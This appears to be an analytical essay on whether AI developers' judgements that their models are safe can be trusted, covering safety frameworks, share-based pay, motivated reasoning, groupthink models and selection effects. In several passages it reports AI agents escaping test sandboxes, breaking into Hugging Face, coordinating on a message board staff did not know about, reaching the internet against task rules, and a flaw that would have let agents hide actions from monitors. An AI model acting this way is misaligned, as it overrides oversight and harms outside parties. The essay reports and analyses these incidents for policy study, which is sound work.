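# Incentives, Internal Dissent and the Reliability of AI Developers' Judgements about Safety

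## How AI developers decide that a system is safe, and what the deciders stand to gain

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then decides whether the model is safe enough to release by applying its safety framework, a policy the company writes itself that states which abilities require which safeguards. It explains its decision in a system card, published with the model, or in a risk report, a periodic account of how much danger its models pose. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to supply one, but the company still decides whether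 a particular model is safe enough to release.

The people who decide whether an AI system is safe have a conflict of interest, because they gain if they decide that it is. Researchers, executives and campaigners disagree about how much this matters.

### One release, from the first test to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure step by step. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to that document for the company's deployment rules.

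OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. It then compares the scores with levels it set in advance. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments.

The group compares the model with two capability thresholds, above which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. OpenAI leaves the finding to "holistic judgment" rather than test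 scores alone, so the group may decide that a test was unsound or ask experts for a closer study.

When a model is over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. It must try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

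OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the chair and members of the group of safety experts, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the results and report suspected breaches of the policy, which the company investigates itself.

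OpenAI added detail in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The review before staff use matters because developers already use their strongest models for their own AI research with little outside oversight, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out. According to OpenAI's post, determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser wording than in the 2025 text. This is only weak evidence that the process has changed, because the post is a blog post and not the policy.

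In August 2026, OpenAI's handling of an unreleased model named Astra showed how much discretion the procedure leaves. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI called its finding preliminary and did not classify Astra as Critical. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and promised tests by government agencies and independent organisations. Later that month, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. To its credit, OpenAI paused work before its rule strictly required it to. But it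 also chose the classification and the remedy, and was now rewriting the rule, through a process in which leadership again has the final say.

Other developers are vaguer about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for managing risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only what companies had written down by 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

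Anthropic has an unusual control structure. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a body named the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust or the founders. The directors of a Delaware company can dismiss its chief executive, so the majority chosen by the Trust could in principle stop a release. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by the share-trading firm Augment that predates the public prospectus, describes the five trustees as financially disinterested. If that is right, people without a financial stake choose most of the board, although the managers and reviewers below it still own shares.

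When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured a promise that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important of twenty concessions. The promise is hard to enforce because directors may weigh those financial interests without noticing.

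### What a delay costs, and whom

A reviewer who recommends delaying a finished model's release by three months still draws a salary, but the delay could reduce the value of the reviewer's shares, which at these companies can be worth far more than the salary.

Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a set time. Anyone who leaves earlier forfeits the unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Those who stayed could sell their vested shares after Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November. The shares went on sale at $83 and, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), closed the first day at $97.17. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* reports that the chance to sell made many employees millionaires overnight.

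Employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Lock-up agreements, which bar existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing, hold most of the rest back for up to 180 days, or until about the middle of May 2027. At the first day's closing price, an imaginary employee with 50,000 vested shares would have $4.86 million in stock. If the employee sold a tenth for $486,000, the remaining shares would be worth $4.37 million. If news of a delayed model then took 20% off the price, it would cost this person about $875,000. Nobody knows whether a delay would move the price that far, and investors might even reward caution. But a reviewer in this position has a financial reason to care how investors would react, and it is strongest in the months right after the listing.

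The sums are larger for the founders, but their charitable pledges complicate the incentive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that each of the seven is worth over $20 billion and that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That leaves each with about $4 billion, and someone who plans to give a fortune away may still want it to be large. The founders also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

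Anthropic can afford to delay new models for a few months, but its long-term commitments depend on fast growth. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, and the listing then raised some $79 billion more. Its total commitments, however, come to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing. That equals thirteen years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. Only fast growth can pay for these commitments, and that growth depends on new models. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety needs and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He added that the money strengthened its resolve.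 The cash figures support him for the coming year, but they are much weaker evidence about the years after that.

OpenAI has not listed, so its staff's main payday is still to come. It filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for a listing because of the work still to do on safety, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The company may be giving up money for caution, but it is hard to tell how much, because the same report says the finance chief had already told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. By 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was seeking up to $20 billion from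 private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest in a larger round at a higher valuation fell short. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at $39 billion, so the company has to keep persuading investors.

Developers have incentives besides money to judge a system safe. A developer that waits may lose its lead to a rival that does not, and executives worry about Chinese competitors as well as each other. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, remains more protective than that rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Researchers' standing among colleagues also matters. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told the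 New York Times, in an article also carried by The Irish Times, that AI researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. If a member of OpenAI's advisory group often recommends delay, the executives whose launches were late decide whether to reappoint that member.

Belief in the mission is the hardest of these motives to classify. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Someone who believes that a careful company must stay ahead of its competitors has an unselfish reason to release on time. OpenAI's leaders have argued that spreading the technology widely makes the world safer, which also favours release. A reviewer can sincerely hold either view while also owning shares in the company.

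A developer can also lose by wrongly judging a system safe. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI in November and is asking a court to take away its profits from the practices at issue. The penalties are smaller for a developer that breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

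### Four routes to the same sentence

None of this proves that anyone's judgement is bad. Several different things could be wrong with it, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a test might measure whether a model can break into a guarded network, with the danger level fixed in advance at success in 20% of attempts. If the model succeeds in 17% of attempts in one run, the assessor might write, "This model is safe to release."

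The assessor may be lying. A second run gave 31%, the assessor believes the second run, and leaves it out.

The assessor may instead look hard at the 31% result, find that one server had the wrong settings, and discard the run. Nobody checks the servers behind the 17% result, because that result is welcome. This is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely, and often unknowingly, weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want.

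A selection effect can shift a group's opinion without anyone distorting the evidence or changing their mind. Some people would have thought 17% was too close to 20%, but they left last year or never applied, and those who remain interpret the number as they always have.

An assessor can also make an honest error. The assessor does one run and checks it properly, but three months later somebody finds a better way of prompting the model and gets 31%. An assessor with no shares in the company would have made the same mistake. OpenAI allows for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

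The four explanations look identical from outside but call for different remedies. Subpoenas and fines work against liars but do little about a sincere person who checks only the unwelcome results. Taking away that person's shares might help, but it would not bring back the colleagues who left, and only better tests can cure honest error. The California case shows how easily the four can be confused. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public, which amounts to a charge of lying. In a statement that appears in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he also blames an internal culture that puts growth above safety, and such a culture could have the same effect without anyone lying. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered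 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson answers that every major developer has run into the same problem, which is closer to a plea of honest error. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

### Objecting, leaving and telling

An employee who disagrees with a judgement that a system is safe can dissent internally, by telling a manager, speaking up in a meeting or using a formal complaints channel. The decision still rests with the chief executive and the board. An employee can also resign, which ends their part in the work. They may leave silently, and some departing staff have signed non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid them to criticise the company. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, a regulator or the public, and an employee can do it without resigning.

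One act can be two of these at once, as when Coxon resigned and published his reasons. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that he had said in public what they had all been saying, so the dissent existed before outsiders heard it.

How much others should rely on an AI developer's judgement that its system is safe depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether owning shares, rivalry with other companies and loyalty change what people at these companies believe about risk, or only what they say. The second is whether dissent inside a company corrects distorted beliefs before the model is released. The third is whether outside assessors, whom the developer does not employ, judge any better, given that many of them need the developer to give them access to the model.

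## The case for trusting developers' own judgement

Someone can accept that AI developers have a conflict of interest and still think they are the best judges of their own models. Their staff know the models better than anyone else. The staff would suffer in a disaster like everyone else, and some of them entered the field because AI frightened them. Developers have also published embarrassing findings and held back products, to their own disadvantage. They have made most of these points in their own documents.

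### What staff can see

A developer's researchers follow a model from the start of its training. They can read the training logs, compare the model with versions that outsiders will never use, and use it in their own work for months, while an outside tester may get only days or weeks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such internal version, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and generating data and the company has no plans to release.

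Working with a model can reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model, trained for long tasks, that some staff had begun to use. They ran into new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. An outsider who ran the old tests would presumably have missed the failures too.

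Outsiders also lack the means to run some experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried retraining it to see whether an attacker could make it do serious biological or cyber harm. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for this. OpenAI therefore asked outside experts to review its methods over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment themselves. It changed the experiment in response to some of their advice and explained why it rejected the rest.

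But outsiders know less partly because developers tell them less. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers only models and information that it plans to release or deploy. It grants deeper access when it thinks a test needs it, and it must approve what the testers publish. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot, they found weaknesses that the company then had to patch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. A developer can share its inside knowledge, so the argument supports giving outsiders better access at least as much as it supports leaving the decision to the company.

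Staff also see less than people might expect, because AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies and other AI systems check most of it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's own figures that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. People read about 50 of these, or roughly one in a million of all the transcripts. People still decide whether to release a model, but AI agents help to filter and summarise the test results. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the message board its agents used before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

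### A disaster would ruin the company too

A developer that caused a disaster could lose its customers, its licence to operate and all its share value, and a big enough disaster would kill some of its own staff. It therefore has a strong reason to find out the truth about its models, because wrongly believing them safe could destroy the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes close to this argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

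The argument works well for accidents that a company could pay for, but much less well for larger ones, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A developer worth $2 trillion would go bankrupt whether its model did $2 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, and in the second case other people would bear the remaining $48 trillion. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

Suppose this developer would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model now instead of in three months. Its staff correctly estimate that releasing now carries a one in a thousand chance of a $50 trillion disaster, and waiting would remove the danger. The shareholders' expected loss from releasing now is a thousandth of $2 trillion, or $2 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain. The expected loss to everyone together is $50 billion, so the developer ought to wait, even if early release is worth another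 $10 billion to its customers. The shareholders would prefer to wait only if the risk were above one in 200.

In this example, the staff have estimated the danger perfectly, and the company still calls the model safe enough when the public would not. So self-interest can make a developer want an accurate estimate of the risk without giving it the right view of how much risk to accept.

The natural reply is that people make these decisions, and they can lose more than bankruptcy would take from them. An executive who expects to die in a catastrophe, along with their children, has more at stake than their shares. Problems also tend to start small, and lawsuits over small ones give a developer reason to fix faults before they can cause a large disaster. California, for example, is already suing OpenAI over a break-in that killed nobody.

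This is a good reply, and executives' concern for their own lives and families probably explains a lot of the caution described below. But their incentives still differ from society's, because those lives are a tiny part of what a global catastrophe would destroy, and people do accept some risk to their lives for a large enough reward.

Competition makes the gap wider. If an executive believes that a rival will soon build the same system anyway, waiting gives up the market without making anyone much safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but that he does not think the field as a whole should greatly speed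 up the research. He may well judge the danger correctly even though his company is still moving towards it.

### Fear and candour

Pachocki's essay is also the best evidence for the claim about motives. He recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines smarter than people. He writes that they stayed at the office wondering how to alert others instead of admiring the scores. He now believes that no developer has solved alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His company published this on its own website, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to reassure the public.

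Fear of the technology has also been a reason to build it. According to the same essay, OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because its leaders thought they could influence the outcome only from the frontier. A reviewer who fears the technology will probably look harder for danger, unless they fear a careless rival more. It is hard to know how many employees at any of these companies fall into either group.

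The embarrassing findings are easier to check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the very hard hacking tasks they were given. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, never did. The 56% figure is awkward to publish, but putting it next to Astra's result made the new model look better.

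OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September 2026 has no such advantage. A model in training got through a badly filtered network service and asked an outside chatbot a question, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), citing the company's report, says that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run went on for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI could have left out the timings, and its choice to include them makes deliberate lying a less likely explanation for its mistakes, though outsiders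 cannot tell how many other findings it has kept to itself.

### What caution has cost

Anyone can claim to be careful, so defenders point to decisions in which a developer gave something up. Such decisions are most convincing when nothing forced the developer to make them.

The best example on that test is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release a model named Mythos Preview to the public until it had better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic gave up public sales of its strongest model based on its own tests, before the summer's break-ins. Yet only two months earlier it had withdrawn its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model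 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes, so any such pause would now be voluntary.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after an incident. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by whatever it monitors. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is trivial for a company that lost $39 billion in 2025, and the lost weeks probably mattered more.

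OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its post it gave that break-in as one of two reasons for the added urgency. The other was the preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt work on it anyway. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same document, judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a group of testers.

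Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies were judging different models, so both may have been right, but outsiders had no good way to check.

The second OpenAI pause followed the incident of 20 September. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, decided for itself that its protections were now sufficient, and resumed on 1 October.

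In the middle of that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No law or regulator required this. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The timing was commercially awkward because the company's annual developer conference opened the next day, though it was politically convenient because AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the same day.

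The financial cost is hard to estimate and may have been modest. OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame (2026), so customers waited seven weeks for a better version of the flagship. The decision is still good evidence for the defenders, because the safety staff said no to a nearly finished product and the company listened. The evidence would be stronger if the decision had not come after three months of incidents and in a week when officials in Washington were watching.

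Anthropic has disclosed less about its own delays. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Exame, Anthropic said in a separate text in November that it had tightened its testing rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. These measures, too, followed incidents. Pistillo and colleagues count escapes and similar failures at all the leading developers in 2026. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also confirmed in November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted, what it cost or who ordered it.

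A spokesperson added that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". On the day that statement appeared, the company's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of delays, or equally to that day's other news that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control their unreleased models.

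### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published a second essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", in which he proposed that all developers agree to stop at a common limit. He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that it has not seen, takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averages these and reverses the sign:

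log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI tested its models on code excluded from their training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (equivalent to 2.1 tokens), began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

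Pachocki proposed limits that developers would be "committed to not crossing" until they could understand and monitor their models better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such progress, a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Sam Altman endorsed the essay, which followed a summer and autumn of incidents, and linked it to the standards that developers had promised to work on under an accord with the White House.

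Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage because, as Pachocki admitted, they show competitors where the company stands. The limit itself has required no sacrifice from OpenAI so far. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that the essay names neither a first limit nor a date. The essay also does not say who would verify that a developer had made enough progress to go further, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

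Perplexity would also miss much of the progress in AI models. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted it. Pachocki lists this weakness himself and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

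Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data. That is a start, but publishing a score does not commit a company to stop at a particular score. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also called for developers to slow down together, but Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

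## The case that self-interest and selection distort that judgement

Sceptics argue that staff can misjudge a model's danger even when they know it well and would suffer in a disaster. They say that a careful expert can still reason towards the answer they want, and that people who share a company's fate can find its bad news harder to face. Hiring can also skew the balance of opinion within a company even if every employee reasons perfectly, and competition can push a company into risks that its staff understand and dislike.

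### Harder questions for unwelcome results

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wishes bias the search. They recall supporting facts more readily than opposing ones, and apply whichever rules of evidence help. They don't notice this bias, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

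People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. When Kunda gave people an article claiming caffeine was dangerous for women, women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference. Someone assessing an AI system who looks for faults only in the alarming test run does the same, and can feel rigorous because each check is sensible on its own.

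Expertise only partly protects judgement from self-interest. Kunda reviews evidence that people can read a study closely, tell its strong methods from its weak ones, and still rate it lower because they dislike its conclusion. A developer's researchers may therefore know far more about a model than any outsider and still favour the answer that suits them.

Kunda also stresses that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a plausible argument. If a developer's staff watched a model break into a bank, they could hardly explain it away, but much of the evidence about AI is less clear. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons when it announced a new safety policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk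 is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A reviewer could use this evidence to argue plausibly for whichever answer they preferred.

People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgement to others. In the studies Kunda describes, this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify it, which suggests that a developer's staff should know from the start that someone will check their work. The people in those studies had no preferred answer, so the effect may be weaker on staff who own shares in the developer.

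### How denial spreads through a group

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled a group of people who work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. Each then decides whether to carry on (effort = 1) or stop (effort = 0). Carrying on has a cost, c. Later the project pays each person

U = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Here θ is the project's value, which is θH after good news and θL after bad news. Good news has probability q. A share α of a person's result depends on their own choice, and the rest depends on their colleagues.

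While they wait for the outcome, people enjoy hope and suffer dread, and s measures how much these feelings matter to them. After bad news, a person can accept it and stop, or endure a small mental strain, m, to push it out of their mind and carry on hopefully.

What colleagues do affects this choice. If θL is positive, the work is still worth something when the news is bad. Colleagues who ignore the news keep working, which improves everyone's prospects and makes the truth easier to accept, so denial limits itself. If θL is negative, carrying on does damage. Every colleague who ignores the warning adds to the losses, which makes the truth more painful and denial more tempting. Bénabou shows that the same group can then settle into either realism or denial, for some values of s, if

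(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

The left side reflects the ordinary appeal of believing good news, and the right side is the harm each person suffers from other people's denial.

For example, suppose that good news has a 90% chance, that the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad, and that half of each person's result depends on colleagues. The left side is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the condition holds. Suppose also that carrying on lowers a person's payoff by 1, ignoring the news lowers it by 0.5, feelings count 0.6 times as much as real outcomes, and nobody discounts the future. After bad news, a person's total payoff is as follows.

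| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | 0 | −8 |
| The person ignores it | −0.5 | −6.7 |

If everyone accepts the news, they all stop and nobody loses anything. Someone who accepts it while their colleagues carry on loses 5 through the colleagues' work and another 3 through dread, a total of −8. Someone who joins the denial loses 10 on the project and 1.5 on effort and self-deception, but gains 4.8 in hope, a total of −6.7. The hope is worth 4.8 because they know they tend to ignore bad news, so they trust their optimism only as far as the original 90% odds. At those odds the project is worth 8 to them on average, and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. A person with deluded colleagues is therefore better off joining them, even though everyone would have been better off if they had all accepted the news.

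With the same numbers, someone who worked alone and bore the full result of their choice would always accept the news. This weakens the argument that staff will judge well because a disaster would hurt them too. In Bénabou's model, tying people's fortunes more closely to a dangerous project makes collective denial more likely. He expects denial most in groups whose members can't easily get out and who work on new, complex technology that usually brings gains but occasionally ends in disaster. Anthropic's employees can resign, but they can't sell most of their shares until about May 2027.

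Bénabou gives the example of Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Its employees held 30% of its stock until the last day and lost their savings along with their jobs. It seems unlikely that so many would have kept their shares if they had known the bank was failing, though some may have been unable to sell.

Leaders also play a large role in the model. Managers' decisions usually affect workers more than workers' decisions affect managers, so workers tend to adopt their managers' attitude to bad news. This can help as well as harm. If Jakub Pachocki is as worried about OpenAI's models as his essays suggest, his staff should find it easier to face bad results.

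The model shows that sensible people could talk each other into denial, but not that any AI developer's staff have done so. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm, so he relied on case studies and official investigations. The outcome is also sensitive to s, how much people care about hope, which no one has measured for an AI company. In the example, everyone faces the facts if s is below 0.5, the group can go either way if it is between 0.5 and 0.65, and nobody faces the facts if it is higher.

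### An optimistic company without a biased employee

Kunda admits that some of the older evidence for motivated reasoning has a simpler explanation. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by official warnings about smoking, but they may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read the warnings. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who sees little danger may have thought so before applying for the job.

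Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified to work at a developer. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, with an average of 10%. Everyone whose estimate is above 10% refuses the job. The 500 who accept have an average estimate of 5%, although nobody has changed their mind or misread any evidence.

Departures and promotions can widen the gap. If everyone above 8% resigns, the 400 who remain have an average estimate of 4%. If the company then promotes the most optimistic quarter of them, whose estimates are below 2%, the new managers have an average of 1%. A manager who surveyed the staff would find 400 well-informed people, none of whom put the risk above 8%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the survey leaves out the 600 engineers who are not at the company.

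None of this proves the company is wrong. If the true risk is 3%, its staff are closer to the truth than the field as a whole. But if the true risk is near 10% and the engineers differ because each has made some honest error, the company has hired the people who underestimated it.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Some people join AI developers because AI frightens them and they want to make it safer. A company could therefore have a safety team that is more worried than the field and a product team that is less worried. Its decisions would depend on which team had more influence, and a survey of all its staff wouldn't show which team did.

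A similar selection happens between companies. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, one of them will take the step more often than is best, because whoever most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. Suppose five developers could each release a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may pay too much because the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimates the item's value.

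Real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would bring the figure below 67%, though it would stay above 20% unless the developers' errors were identical. Bostrom and his co-authors want agents to restrain themselves by following a "principle of conformity". They concede, in a passage quoted in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, that history does not support the principle. Their argument is stronger for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model that anyone can download, than for steps a company can reverse.

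### How a company can do what its staff oppose

Even if most employees judge a risk correctly, the company may take it. Suppose 20 people test a developer's models and all of them think the next release is too dangerous. If ten of them resigned, the company couldn't go ahead. Each would give up $500,000 in unvested shares to stop the release. But anyone who resigns alone loses the money without stopping the release, because the company can hire a replacement, who will probably be less worried. Unless ten of them find each other and agree to resign together, all 20 will stay and the company will release the model.

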